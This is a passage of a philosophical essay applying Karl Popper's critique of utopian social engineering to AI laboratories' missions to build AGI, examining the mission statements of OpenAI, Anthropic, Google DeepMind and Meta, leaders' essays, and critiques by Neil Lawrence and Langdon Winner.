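# Is Building Artificial General Intelligence a Utopian Project in Popper's Sense?

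## What did Popper mean by utopian engineering, and what did he propose instead?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, and no existing test settles who is right.

Several of the companies that develop the most capable AI models say they are building AGI for the benefit of all humanity. An aim that large, held by a few organisations, invites comparison with older projects to remake society for everyone's good. Karl Popper (1902–1994) wrote one of the best-known arguments against such projects. He warned against rebuilding a whole society to fit an ideal and recommended fighting known evils one institution at a time. Whether his warning applies to AGI depends on exactly what he objected to. He approved of some large reforms, so his objection was not simply to big plans.

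Popper grew up in Vienna, was briefly a Marxist in 1919 and made his name as a philosopher of science. He held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it, so scientists make progress by looking for their own errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938 led him to turn to political philosophy. He was teaching in New Zealand at the time, and he applied the same idea about errors to government.

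Popper discussed utopian engineering and his alternative to it in three texts. The earliest is the 1940 lecture "Ideal and Reality in Society", which the software blogger leontrolski (2022) reprints in *Karl Popper on rewrites* as a caution to programmers who want to rewrite systems from scratch. Popper (1945) reused most of the lecture almost word for word in chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. *The Poverty of Historicism*, published in a journal from 1944 and as a book in 1957, discusses the same ideas with more attention to the methods of social science.

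### Two ways to reform a society

Popper used "social engineering" as a neutral term for designing or altering institutions, such as schools, courts or police forces, as means to an end. He objected to one form of it, utopian engineering.

The argument for Utopian engineering, which Popper also called holistic, is that acting rationally means pursuing an aim, so a rational person settles the aim before choosing the means. This has to be the ultimate aim, because nobody can tell whether a partial aim serves the ultimate one without knowing what the ultimate one is. In politics, this means the reformer needs a blueprint of the ideal state, at least in outline, before choosing a route to it and beginning on practical measures. Popper called this reasoning convincing and attractive, and thought its appeal made it more dangerous.

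Popper proposed piecemeal engineering instead, in which the reformer looks for the greatest and most urgent evils in society and fights those. A piecemeal engineer may have a blueprint of the good society and hope that mankind will reach it one day. But he knows that perfection is far off, if anyone can attain it at all, and that people now alive have a claim on him too. They can claim help when they suffer and protection from avoidable misery, though perhaps not happiness, which institutions cannot supply. Holding a grand ideal, even one that looks out of reach, therefore does not make someone a Utopian engineer. Popper expressly declined to argue that Utopias never come true, and pointed out that people had once thought it impossible to secure peace within a state.

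Popper proposed starting from evils mainly because people can agree about them. Those who suffer can judge their own condition, and others can hardly deny that they would not want to change places with them. Hardly anyone can judge whether a blueprint for a whole society would work, whether life under it would be better, or how much suffering it would take to get there. Popper concluded that people who agree that something is an evil can bargain over the remedy and settle the matter democratically. But he saw no method of argument that could bring together people who disagree about the ideal society, and he expected force to decide.

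Popper still had ambitious goals. The lecture that leontrolski reprints ends with a list of problems for his own generation to tackle, including unemployment, unequal opportunity and war between states.

Health insurance is one of Popper's own examples of a blueprint for a single institution. Suppose that sick people in some country often go untreated because they cannot pay. A piecemeal reformer drafts an insurance scheme, writes down what it ought to achieve (fewer untreated patients, at a premium most households can afford) and leaves the courts, schools and property laws unchanged. Two years later fewer people go untreated, but the queues at clinics have doubled. Since little else has changed, the scheme is the most likely cause. The government opens more clinics or adjusts the fees, then checks the results again. If the scheme fails, parliament repeals it and the country is roughly where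 it was.

Suppose that a Utopian reformer in the same country sees untreated illness as a symptom of a rotten social order and redesigns the state. Within a few years, the reformer introduces new property laws, schools, courts, ministries for food and housing, and a new health service. In the third year, more infants die. The cause could be the health service, the food ministry, the flight of doctors who lost their houses, or a hard winter. Each ministry has a reason to blame another, and patients who complain look like enemies of the new order. The reformer cannot go back to the old system because it no longer exists.

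Econlib's *fine tuning policy*, a blog essay on Popper, offers American health care as a counter-example to his optimism about piecemeal reform. Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav, whose book the essay discusses, trace the American system to the process Popper recommended. Someone noticed a problem, a policy followed, and the policy created a new problem, until repeated fixes had made the system overcomplicated and fragile. The essay argues that small steps add up to improvement only where feedback is quick and accurate and the person receiving it has an incentive to act on it, conditions that car designers have but social policymakers seldom do. The criticism is fair. Small steps don't guarantee improvement, and a reformer who makes them without checking the results is not doing what Popper asked. But poor feedback doesn't justify redesigning the whole system from a blueprint, and the essay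 doesn't claim that it does. It finds Finkelstein and Einav's own plan for starting over unconvincing.

### Why Popper thought the Utopian method fails

Popper's most general objection was that nobody knew how a whole society would respond to a plan for it. Such knowledge comes from experience, and nobody had enough experience of rebuilding societies. He wrote that the sociology needed for large-scale engineering was "simply non-existent".

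The Utopian engineer replies that we can get the experience we lack from experiments, and that these must be large because socialism in one factory or one village would teach us little about a modern mass society. Popper agreed that an isolated village is a poor test, since reformers want to know how a measure works under normal social conditions. But he rejected the assumption that a social experiment must recast the whole structure of a society, so that a modest experiment can only mean recasting a very small one. A new tax or penal reform is also an experiment. It takes place in ordinary life, and its effects spread through the whole of society, though most of society stays as it was. Popper counted even the opening of a shop as a social experiment, and held that everything we know about social conditions comes from experiments of this kind.

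Large social experiments are risky and hard to learn from. In *The Poverty of Historicism* Popper describes a reformer who goes step by step, compares the results he expected with the results he got, and avoids reforms so complex that, in a phrase Econlib quotes, he cannot "disentangle causes and effects". The infant deaths in the redesigned state illustrate this problem. Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on the book, explains that the holistic "experiments" Utopian engineers like to talk about are experiments only in the sense that nobody knows how they will turn out. They are not a means of acquiring knowledge, because no one can match a particular result to a particular measure. Changing one institution at a time avoids this difficulty and keeps mistakes small enough that the public still wants reform.

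A third objection is political. To rebuild society on one plan, somebody has to hold to the plan against the many people who would prefer something else. Popper expected this to require strong central rule by a few, and probably a dictatorship. He argued that even a benevolent dictator would struggle to find out whether his measures did any good, because authoritarian rule discourages people from complaining. The problem is worse for the Utopian engineer, because reconstruction causes great inconvenience for years. He has to ignore many complaints, and he cannot reliably separate the reasonable ones from the rest.

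*The Poverty of Historicism* adds that not everyone will fit the plan. As Knowt records the point, the planner then tries to change the people, through education and propaganda, instead of the plan. This leaves no way to test whether the plan has succeeded, because the planner takes discontent as evidence that the citizens need to be changed further, not that the new society is bad.

This objection depends on circumstances more than Popper's others do. He had in mind states with police and censors, and he wrote only that central rule was "likely" to lead to dictatorship. The argument as he stated it would not apply to a change that spread through a whole society by purchase or imitation, with nobody in command, though one could still ask who would hear complaints about it.

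Another problem is that rebuilding a society takes longer than its reformers can expect to stay in charge, and ideals change in the meantime, especially during upheaval. If their successors adopt a new ideal, the steps already taken may lead away from it, and their own successors may change it again. Popper added that when an ideal is very distant, it is hard to tell whether a given step leads towards it or away from it. He thought reformers could avoid these problems only by believing in one unchanging ideal and in rational methods for discovering both what it is and how to reach it. But in his view even Plato, the main target of the book's first volume, could offer only intuition, and reformers whose intuitions conflict have no rational way to settle their disagreement.

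Popper's last objection is that people who have made great sacrifices for a blueprint become dogmatic about it, and powerful interests come to depend on its success. He contrasts this with a politics in which office-holders look out for their own mistakes instead of explaining them away, a practice he considered the whole secret of scientific method.

The objections about changing ideals and dogmatic attachment can both apply to the same project, and in practice each problem makes the other worse. The public's ideals change, while past sacrifices and the interests that have grown up around the project keep the old plan going.

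Popper also anticipated a compromise, in which a more cautious Utopian would sweep away existing institutions once and then proceed by small steps. He argued that a newly built society will be full of mistakes, which only long and patient correction can remove. If we have to rely on such correction anyway, sweeping the old institutions away was unnecessary. Anyone who finds patient correction insufficiently radical will have to sweep institutions away again, with no better prospects than before.

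### Historicism, a different mistake

Besides these objections to people who want to steer society, Popper criticized historicism, his term for the belief that history follows laws or a destiny from which its future course can be predicted. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014), a study of Popper, Leo Strauss and Hannah Arendt, contrasts the historicist with the engineer by the questions each asks about an institution. The historicist asks where it came from and what part it plays in the development of history, while the engineer asks whether it serves our aims and, if not, how to change it.

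Marx is Popper's example of a thorough historicist. Marx ridiculed blueprints for society because he held that society develops according to its own laws and that people can at most ease changes that are coming anyway. Plato also believed in a law of history, by which states decay, but he thought an extraordinary effort of design could stop the decay. A Utopian engineer can therefore also be a historicist, taking the goal from the supposed course of history and then building institutions to reach it. In Popper's reading, both Marx and Plato wanted to get rid of the old social world entirely.

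His main argument against historical prophecy is short. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. The growth of knowledge affects the course of society.
2. Nobody can predict today what people will only come to know tomorrow, since to predict it would be to know it already.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of society.

The argument is strongest against forecasts of the whole course of history. Popper accepted scientific prediction, which states what will follow under given conditions, and distinguished it from prophecy about where mankind is heading. Under this distinction, an economist can still predict the effect of a tariff.

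Popper also objected to historicism on moral grounds. People who believe that something is bound to happen may feel free to stop resisting it, and those who announce that it is inevitable may help to bring it about. He was thinking of intellectuals who declared in the 1930s and 1940s that totalitarianism was the future. This objection does not apply to a Utopian engineer who thinks the future is open and has decided what it should contain. We therefore have to judge whether someone is a historicist by what they think is unavoidable, and whether they are a Utopian engineer by what they are trying to build and how.

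### Caution, improvisation and the designer of whole machines

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper set no upper limit on the size of a piecemeal reform. By Knowt's account, he allowed that a piecemeal engineer might tackle a constitution, and that piecemeal methods might eventually change the class structure of a society. Piecemeal engineers differ from holists in their caution and readiness for surprises. A piecemeal engineer begins with an open mind about how far the reform will go and uses the results to decide, whereas the holist, in a passage that Cornelissen quotes, has decided in advance that a complete reconstruction is "possible and necessary".

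Popper then claimed that nobody has ever really carried out a holistic plan, because it is impossible to do so. A planner who sets out to remake everything at once meets repercussions within months that he did not foresee. He has to respond to them hastily, one at a time, with whatever measures are available, and he ends up improvising repairs instead of carrying out the plan. Popper called this "unplanned planning".

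The same would happen in the redesigned state. When the infant deaths rose, the government would ration milk, recall some doctors, and dismiss a minister, none of which would be in its blueprint. This would not be piecemeal engineering, even though each measure is small and responds to a visible problem, because nobody chose the size of the original change in order to learn from it, or kept the rest of society steady to see what each repair did. Adjustment along the way is therefore weak evidence that a project is piecemeal, since every large project has to adjust. Better evidence is whether its leaders, before they started, limited the size of the change, wrote down what they expected, and kept a way to reverse it.

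Popper's second clarification answers an objection based on mechanical engineering. Mechanical engineers plan complicated machines as a whole, and they may even plan the factory that will make the machine before building either. If that is rational, the Utopian engineer asks, why is it irrational to plan a society in the same way?

Popper answers that an engineer can design a whole engine or factory because he or his predecessors have already made the mistakes. The design of a new engine draws on small improvements made in many earlier engines, and the plan for a factory draws on similar corrections in older factories. Even then, the engineer first builds a model and adjusts its parts many times before drawing up final plans, and few manufacturers would put an engine into production from a blueprint alone, however distinguished the designer. In Popper's view, wholesale design works only after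 piecemeal work has supplied a great deal of detailed experience, and only within the range of that experience.

Popper allowed designing something as a whole only when the designers had a record of corrected mistakes, and he denied that planners of whole societies had one. The condition applies separately to each thing a project changes. For example, a firm that has built engines for forty years knows a good deal about the next engine, but it may know very little about how a cheap engine in every household will affect towns, wages or the air. Successful bench tests are not evidence about those effects.

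### Is the distinction a real one?

Cornelissen doubts that Popper can separate piecemeal from Utopian engineering, and gives two arguments. The first starts from Popper's own wording. Popper writes that the knowledge for large-scale engineering does not exist "at present", and that it is unreasonable to expect a complete reconstruction to work "at once". This wording allows that wholesale reconstruction might become rational once planners have learned enough. If so, no principle divides the two methods, and whether a programme is acceptable depends on how the experiments turn out, not on its planned scale.

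Popper saw the problem and answered it by appealing to caution and an open mind. He supported this answer with two factual claims: that no one can gather in one place all the knowledge a holistic project would need, and that no reformer can stand outside the society he is reforming. Cornelissen replies that this makes the distinction depend on the reformer's attitude rather than on the reform, and that people choose a scientific attitude to politics because they value it.

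The other, deeper argument starts from Popper's sharp distinction between facts and decisions. Science can show which means will work, but it cannot prove that an end is right. Yet Popper wanted to claim that fighting suffering is a more rational aim than pursuing an ideal, and that it is rational to approach politics as a piecemeal engineer. Cornelissen argues that neither claim follows from the narrow, scientific idea of rationality on which Popper's method officially rests. Popper needs a wider idea that covers reasoning about ends, but his own theory gives him no way to justify it. Without it he risks decisionism, the view that political choices are ultimately decisions for which no one can give reasons. Popper partly admitted this when he called his own commitment to argument an "irrational faith in reason".

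The argument about rationality seems right, though limited. Popper gave a practical argument, not a proof, for putting the relief of suffering before the pursuit of an ideal. He argued that people who disagree about almost everything can still agree that hunger or untreated illness is bad, and that this agreement lets them act without coercing each other. This won't persuade someone who doesn't care about avoiding coercion, but most people who claim to act for everyone's benefit do care, and the argument has force against them.

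The argument from scale is weaker than it seems. Popper can accept that the permissible size of a reform grows with experience, since his example of the machine designer illustrates exactly this, and a limit that shifts can still separate piecemeal from utopian engineering. The real weakness of his answer is that attitudes are hard to inspect. Any planner can claim to have an open mind, and many sincerely believe they do. To be useful, the distinction has to rest on arrangements that an outsider can check: what the project is for, how much it changes in one step, whether someone records failures, and who can stop it.

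### Five tests

Popper left no such checklist. The five tests below are this report's summary of his objections, informed by his remarks on caution and on the machine designer.

| Test | Question to ask of a project | Piecemeal answer | Utopian answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | What is it for? | Removing an evil that people can recognise now | Reaching an ideal state of society |
| Scope | How much does it change at once? | One institution, or as much as past experience covers | Society as a whole, by prior decision |
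| Correction | Can people notice a mistake, trace its cause and undo it? | Yes, because most other things stay the same | No, because too much changes together |
| Control | Who decides, and do those affected have a say? | Many people, who can object and be heard | A few people, who must discount complaints |
| Attachment | Would its backers change or drop the plan? | Yes, if results are bad or aims shift | No, because they have sacrificed or invested too much |

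The test of scope is based on the objection from ignorance, and the test of correction is based on the difficulty of tracing causes. The test of attachment covers both the ideals that change along the way and the interests that resist the change. Popper gave no rule for weighing one objection against another, and a project can do well on some tests and badly on others. For example, a government that imposed health insurance by decree and jailed its critics would fail the test of control, even if the scheme itself were modest in scope.

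## Do the laboratories' missions amount to a plan for society as a whole?

The laboratories have published mission statements of a sentence or two and long essays by their chief executives that bear on the tests of aim and scope. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the essays as "competing blueprints for superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive work), but few of them contain a blueprint in Popper's stricter sense.

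### The missions

In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's 2018 Charter used almost the same words, but also defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman no longer gives a definition. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set three goals: an AI system that increasingly automates research, a faster-growing economy whose gains are widely shared, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. Unlike the AGI of the Charter, which works in people's place, a personal AGI is something a person uses. Euronews (2026) compared the principles of 2018 and 2026 and found that AGI had gone from the company's central concern to one part of a wider rollout of AI.

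OpenAI has also changed the mission statement in its American tax filings. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that the filing for 2024 no longer contained the word "safely" or the old promise that a need for financial returns would not constrain the work. The software developer Simon Willison traced the wording over the years in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026) and found that OpenAI had cut it to one general sentence. The filing is weak evidence of a retreat from safety, since Altman and Pachocki still write that powerful systems must remain safe and under human control. The remaining sentence matters more for the test of aim, because in it OpenAI names a beneficiary, all of humanity, but no particular problem.

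Anthropic initially describes its work more modestly on its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*. It commits to building dependable systems and studying AI's opportunities and risks, and it calls AI companies one piece of a big puzzle. But the values listed further down include the far more ambitious task of "safely guiding the world through a technological revolution". Anthropic's legal purpose has become less ambitious over time. In 2021 it was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to an incorporation document that Willison quotes in another post. The company now gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A company can benefit people without trying to improve their culture, so the newer wording is further from what Popper attacked.

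In 2025, Google DeepMind's page *Finding humour in AI* gave the company's mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Elsewhere on its site, Google DeepMind says that AI, and eventually AGI, could drive one of the greatest transformations in history and help to solve humanity's biggest challenges. The site used to be more specific about those challenges. In March 2025, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported in the Taipei Times that the company had removed material on health research and new forms of energy and gave more space to its product, Gemini.

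Meta has moved in the opposite direction. Madhyamam's *Mark Zuckerberg outlines vision for AI 'personal superintelligence'* reports that in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence to everyone". Fortune (2025) found the pitch, largely about AI in smart glasses, underwhelming for the money involved, and asked whether Meta shouldn't at least mention curing cancer. Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, still promises each person a tool, in the form of an agent that works around the clock, a tutor with a doctorate in every subject, and help with starting a business. But it also mentions Biohub, the research organisation that he and his wife started to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century. He now expects that goal to be met much sooner.

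As examples of a narrower mission, Olson suggested building AI systems that reduce medical diagnostic errors by 30 per cent or raise students' proficiency in mathematics by 15 per cent. Anyone could check after a few years whether a laboratory had met such a goal. A mission to benefit all of humanity with AGI can't be checked in the same way, because it doesn't specify how much benefit, of what kind, or compared with what.

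### What the leaders think the result will look like

The fullest picture comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do at a computer. It works alone for days or weeks and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. The essay covers the five to ten years after such a model exists, assuming everything goes right.

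Amodei starts with disease. A few discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology. They tend to come from the same few researchers, often years after they became possible, which suggests to him that talent is the main shortage and that AI could supply it. Experiments on cells and patients take a minimum amount of time, however intelligent the researcher, so he expects 50 to 100 years of progress to take five to ten years and doubts that it could take one. After those five to ten years, he guesses, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

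Much of what Amodei hopes for could come from Popper's list of urgent evils to fight, since almost everyone agrees that cancer is bad. But Amodei also wants people to control their weight, appearance and reproduction, and to have more moments of creative inspiration, love and beauty. These hopes are closer to the pursuit of happiness than to the relief of suffering, which Popper put first.

In the essay, Amodei also describes what he calls a dream scenario, in which poor countries' economies grow by 20 per cent a year, half of it due to better economic decisions made with AI. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply of AI chips, keeps them from its adversaries and gains military superiority. The coalition would offer AI's benefits to countries that support it, until even its opponents found it better to accept the bargain. The result might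 be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand.

Amodei is much less definite about work. He expects people to keep their jobs for a while, because when AI does 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent becomes more valuable. In the long run, he thinks AI will be so capable and cheap that the present economic system will stop making sense. Its replacement might include a universal basic income, an economy run by AI systems that give people resources according to some other principle, or a reputation-based currency from science fiction called "Whuffie points". He doesn't choose among these, and he thinks only a lot of experimentation could show whether any would work.

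Altman's essays are vaguer about the society that would result. In *Our principles* he envisions an excellent life for everyone and flourishing at a level that is hard to imagine today, and suggests that governments may need to consider new economic models. According to AI Culture's *Cognitive Elites and the 'God Machine' Narrative*, his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" gave a timetable: agents capable of real cognitive work in 2025, systems with novel insights in 2026, and then robots that can do tasks in the physical world. This timetable gives no indication of what a school or a court would be like. In 2023 OpenAI expressly denied expecting "an unqualified utopia", though in the same statement it called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important project in human history.

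In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026), Boucher and McAvan quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as calling Iain M. Banks's Culture novels "the best picture of a post-AGI future". In those novels, superintelligent machines called Minds run a society of great abundance in which nobody has to work. Amodei cites the novels too. Boucher and McAvan argue that the novels give technology leaders a ready-made vision to justify disruption now, but they do not claim that the leaders are trying to turn fiction into fact. Their caution is sensible, because admiring a novel about machine government is very different from planning such a government, and Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg all write that people should stay in charge.

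| | Concrete evil | Tool | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman; Altman and Pachocki) | Few, mostly as examples, such as a confusing medical bill | A personal AGI for everyone | Flourishing and prosperity for all, with no institutions described |
| Anthropic's company page | The risks of AI itself | Reliable, steerable systems | A transition that goes well, to an unstated destination |
| Amodei's 2024 essay | Infection, cancer, mental illness, poverty | Powerful AI, in millions of copies | Long lives and secure democracies, with an economy still to be designed |
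| Google DeepMind | Humanity's "biggest challenges", mostly unnamed | Breakthrough technologies | A great transformation, not described |
| Meta | Disease | Personal superintelligence | Whatever people choose for themselves |

### The charge, premise by premise

The case for calling all this Utopian engineering has four premises:

1. AGI, as OpenAI's Charter defines it, would do most paid work.
2. If machines did most paid work, nearly every institution would have to change.
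3. The laboratories know this and want it.
4. To seek such a change deliberately is to remodel society as a whole.

The first premise goes a little further than the definition. A system that outperforms people at a job could do that job, but somebody has to buy it and the law has to allow its use. Altman and Pachocki write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to contribute more through invention than through automation, and predicts more employment in the long run. But the laboratories' customers will decide whether to replace their staff, and they may not share these preferences. A safer premise is that AGI would make it possible, and often profitable, to do most paid work without people.

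The second premise is the most secure. A country might pay pensions out of a tax on wages, tie health insurance to employment and train teenagers for jobs, while its workers bargain by threatening to strike. If wages shrank to a small part of the economy, the pension fund would need another source of money, sick people would need another way to pay a doctor, schools would have to reconsider what they are for, and workers would lose the bargaining power that strikes gave them. These changes would become necessary whether or not anybody wanted them. Even Zuckerberg, the most optimistic of the leaders about jobs, foresees smaller companies, a personal tutor for everyone and a superintelligent lawyer for every litigant, so his forecast also implies changes to firms, schools and courts.

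As for the third premise, the laboratories know that AGI would change society, but foreseeing a change differs from planning it. A doctor may prescribe a drug knowing that it will cause nausea, but would gladly switch to one that didn't. Similarly, if a laboratory's leaders would be content to cure most diseases and leave work, schools and government as they are, the upheaval is a side effect. Some of what the leaders write fits this description, since none of them presents the end of paid work as good in itself. But other large changes are stated goals. Altman and Pachocki list accelerating the economy among their main goals, and Altman explains OpenAI's purchases of computing power, which seem out of proportion to its revenue, by its belief in universal prosperity. Amodei wants AI to help liberal democracy prevail.

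Amodei could reply that he didn't choose the transformation, because he regards the basic development of AI as inevitable and is trying to make it go well. But he also calls the result a world worth fighting for. The third premise is therefore true of faster growth, better health and the spread of democracy. It is unproven for the loss of most jobs, which the leaders mostly hope to soften or avoid.

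The weakest premise in the charge of Utopianism is the last, that the laboratories' missions amount to a plan for society as a whole. Popper's Utopian engineer starts from the ideal state, whereas the laboratories are building the means and letting other people choose most of the ends. Zuckerberg argues that there is no single objective answer to what the best life is, and that individuals should decide for themselves. Altman wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI. Amodei doubts that even powerful AI could run an economy from the centre, and doesn't think governments should hand their economic policy over to it. Unlike Plato's *Republic*, their essays give no basis for deriving a property law or a school system.

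The entente strategy is an exception, because it combines an end with a route to it. The phrase "eternal 1991" also invites comparison with Plato, whom Popper attacked for wanting to stop political change. But governments would have to carry out the strategy, and its goal is the dominance of a kind of government that already exists. Popper defended liberal democracy because citizens can correct it, and under an eternal 1991 voters could still change nearly everything inside their own countries. The strategy is open to other objections, such as that it could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent, but a bid for military superiority is closer to ordinary great-power politics than to a design for an ideal society.

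The laboratories have no blueprint of the kind Popper described, but they aren't piecemeal engineers either, because piecemeal engineers know which institution they are changing and what they expect to happen. Popper's objection from ignorance applies equally to people who set off a change in the whole of society without a plan for it. In one respect they are worse off than the planner, who has written down what the new institutions should achieve and can notice when they fail to.

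### Lawrence's version of the argument

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, has made an explicitly Popperian case against the laboratories that doesn't depend on their having a blueprint for society. *The Open Society and its AI* (2024) is about the people who carry out piecemeal reform, Popper's piecemeal social engineers, whom Lawrence identifies as members of professions such as law, accounting and civil administration. As he reads Popper, an open society solves its problems pragmatically through institutions, and these professions keep those institutions working.

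Lawrence next argues that a large software system is too complicated for one person to understand, so separate teams build the parts and nobody understands the whole. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls the result intellectual debt. Lawrence's main example is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. Neither organisation could control it, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls that errors in the software had often caused.

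Computers have replaced the letters, books and ledgers that the professions used to work with. Software engineers employed by large technology companies now maintain that infrastructure. When something goes wrong, the people who ought to correct it depend on systems they can't inspect. Lawrence compares the companies to the sorcerer's apprentice, who cast a spell he couldn't stop, but says they have also taken away the master's powers. He sees OpenAI as the latest of these apprentices, hoping to develop, deploy and control "general intelligence" solutions to society's problems. He calls the danger "information totalitarianism".

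His argument shows how a society can lose its ability to reform itself piecemeal without anyone having drawn up a plan to replace it, which a search for blueprints would miss. His worry finds some support in Amodei's essay, which imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" helping poor countries to grow. Amodei adds that any such arrangement must respect self-determination, and he doesn't propose replacing judges with AI. Still, if officials come to rely on advice they can't check, they will find it hard to tell a failed policy from bad luck.

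Horizon is an awkward example for Lawrence, however. A public body bought it only to keep the accounts of post offices, and nobody involved was trying to build a general intelligence or remake society. It shows what happens when an institution stops listening to complaints, which can happen as easily in a modest project as in a grand one. The word "totalitarianism" is also too strong, since the companies he describes have no police and no single doctrine. His view of OpenAI's intentions fits its 2026 statements poorly. Altman writes there that key decisions should not belong to AI laboratories alone, though sharing control is much harder than promising to share it.

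Lawrence recommends open development, so that outsiders can examine a system, and better interfaces that let administrators question how it is working. He doesn't propose giving up the technology, and he thinks language models that write code could help build these interfaces. This remedy is piecemeal because it repairs a known fault, which is that professionals can't inspect the software they depend on.

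### Can a product do the work of a law?

Popper was writing about governments, whereas a company sells a product that people can decline to buy. Fast Company Middle East's *What's up with all the tech titan manifestos* similarly argues that the leaders who publish manifestos, though powerful, don't control what happens next and still need something from everyone else. On this view, a laboratory is more like Popper's shopkeeper, whose new shop is a small social experiment, than like a revolutionary government.

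The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the classic reason for doubting that the difference is so great. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) he argued that technologies, like legislation, can settle for generations how people live together. One example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. The machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although no legislature had voted to concentrate the industry. By the late 1970s it had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs.

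Winner also argued that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a particular form of authority. His clearest case was the atomic bomb. A country with such weapons needs a strict chain of command to control them, however democratic the rest of its government may be.

The laboratories' leaders already discuss AI as a question of how political power should be distributed. Altman sees two possible futures, one in which a few companies control superintelligence and another in which people hold that power in a decentralised way. Zuckerberg compares the wide distribution of superintelligence to the checks and balances of democratic government. He also proposes that Meta auction computing power to users, so that it goes to whatever people collectively find most valuable. If superintelligence became as important as he expects, the rules of that auction would matter as much as many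 laws. Amodei, by contrast, wants a coalition of democracies to hold the lead. Each leader would bring about the distribution he proposes partly through decisions on what to build and whom to supply.

Winner's argument therefore weakens the defence that a company only sells a product, especially since someone who never buys the product may still lose a job to it. But it doesn't show that the sellers are Utopian engineers. Winner denied that the tomato harvester was a plot, and its inventors wanted to pick tomatoes cheaply, with no new society in mind. A product can have effects as wide as a law's even when its makers' aims are narrow, so the effects alone don't establish what the makers aimed to do.

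### Amodei's reply

Amodei anticipated part of this criticism at the start of *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he gives avoiding grandiosity as one reason he and Anthropic seldom talk about AI's benefits. He is put off by AI leaders who talk as if it were their mission to bring about the world after AGI single-handedly, like prophets leading their people to salvation. He thinks it "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world", and dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he is similarly restrained about regulation. He argues that governments should intervene as surgically as possible, with limited rules now and stronger ones if evidence of danger accumulates, an approach that resembles Popper's piecemeal social engineering.

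The blogger behind Continuations says the earlier essay uses the language that Amodei warns against. The essay ends by calling the future he describes a thing of "transcendent beauty" that we can help to make real, and the blogger takes this as a sign of faith in machine gods. That reads a lot into a closing flourish. In the introduction, Amodei writes that people need an inspiring vision and "not just a plan to fight fires". This passage is more telling, because fighting fires is a fair description of what Popper recommended.

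Even so, Popper allowed a reformer to hope for an ideal society, provided that the ideal didn't dictate the reforms. Amodei's ideal mostly doesn't, since a country could adopt the malaria vaccine he envisions and ignore his foreign policy. He concedes that not everyone will share the political choices in his vision, and he says his ideas for improving democratic government may be "unrealistically utopian".

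He worries that people who refuse AI's benefits could fall ever further behind, which he calls the "opt-out problem". He rejects coercion and hopes to improve people's understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. This comes close to what Popper's planner does in changing the people instead of the plan, though persuading someone to accept a vaccine is a mild case and often justified. It would be more worrying if developers treated every refusal of AI as a failure of understanding, because some of those who refuse may have noticed a real fault.

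The reply rebuts the accusation that Anthropic's chief executive wants his company to redesign the world by itself. It is less relevant to the scope of the change, because several companies that each disclaim sole responsibility can still bring about a change that none of them planned in full.

### Aim and scope

The laboratories' record on aim is mixed. Disease and extreme poverty are the kind of evil Popper wanted reformers to start from. But a reformer who started from malaria would ask what reduces malaria, and might choose bed nets, a vaccine or a specialised AI model. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is one such model. In pursuing AGI, the laboratories instead start with a general capability and then list the evils it might remove, so the list can grow or shrink, as it has at Google DeepMind and Meta, while the project stays the same.

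The laboratories could fairly answer that general-purpose technologies always develop this way. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity, which no one developed to remove one particular evil and which few people would call utopian. The comparison fits a personal AGI that people use for their own purposes better than it fits the AGI of the Charter, which, unlike electricity, is defined by its ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

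Whether the laboratories' missions amount to a plan for society as a whole depends on whether one counts what a laboratory changes directly or what its leaders expect to follow. A laboratory directly changes only the AI systems on sale, and none has decided, as Popper's holist does, that society must be completely rebuilt. But the laboratories' leaders expect changes to medicine, work, government and the economy within a few years of each other. Popper thought planning should stay within the limits of past experience. The laboratories have plenty of experience in building models and correcting their faults, much like his engine makers, but nobody has comparable experience of a society in which machines can do most paid work. Altman argues that society can gain it along the way, by dealing with each stronger system before the next one arrives.

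## Should AGI be the goal of AI research?

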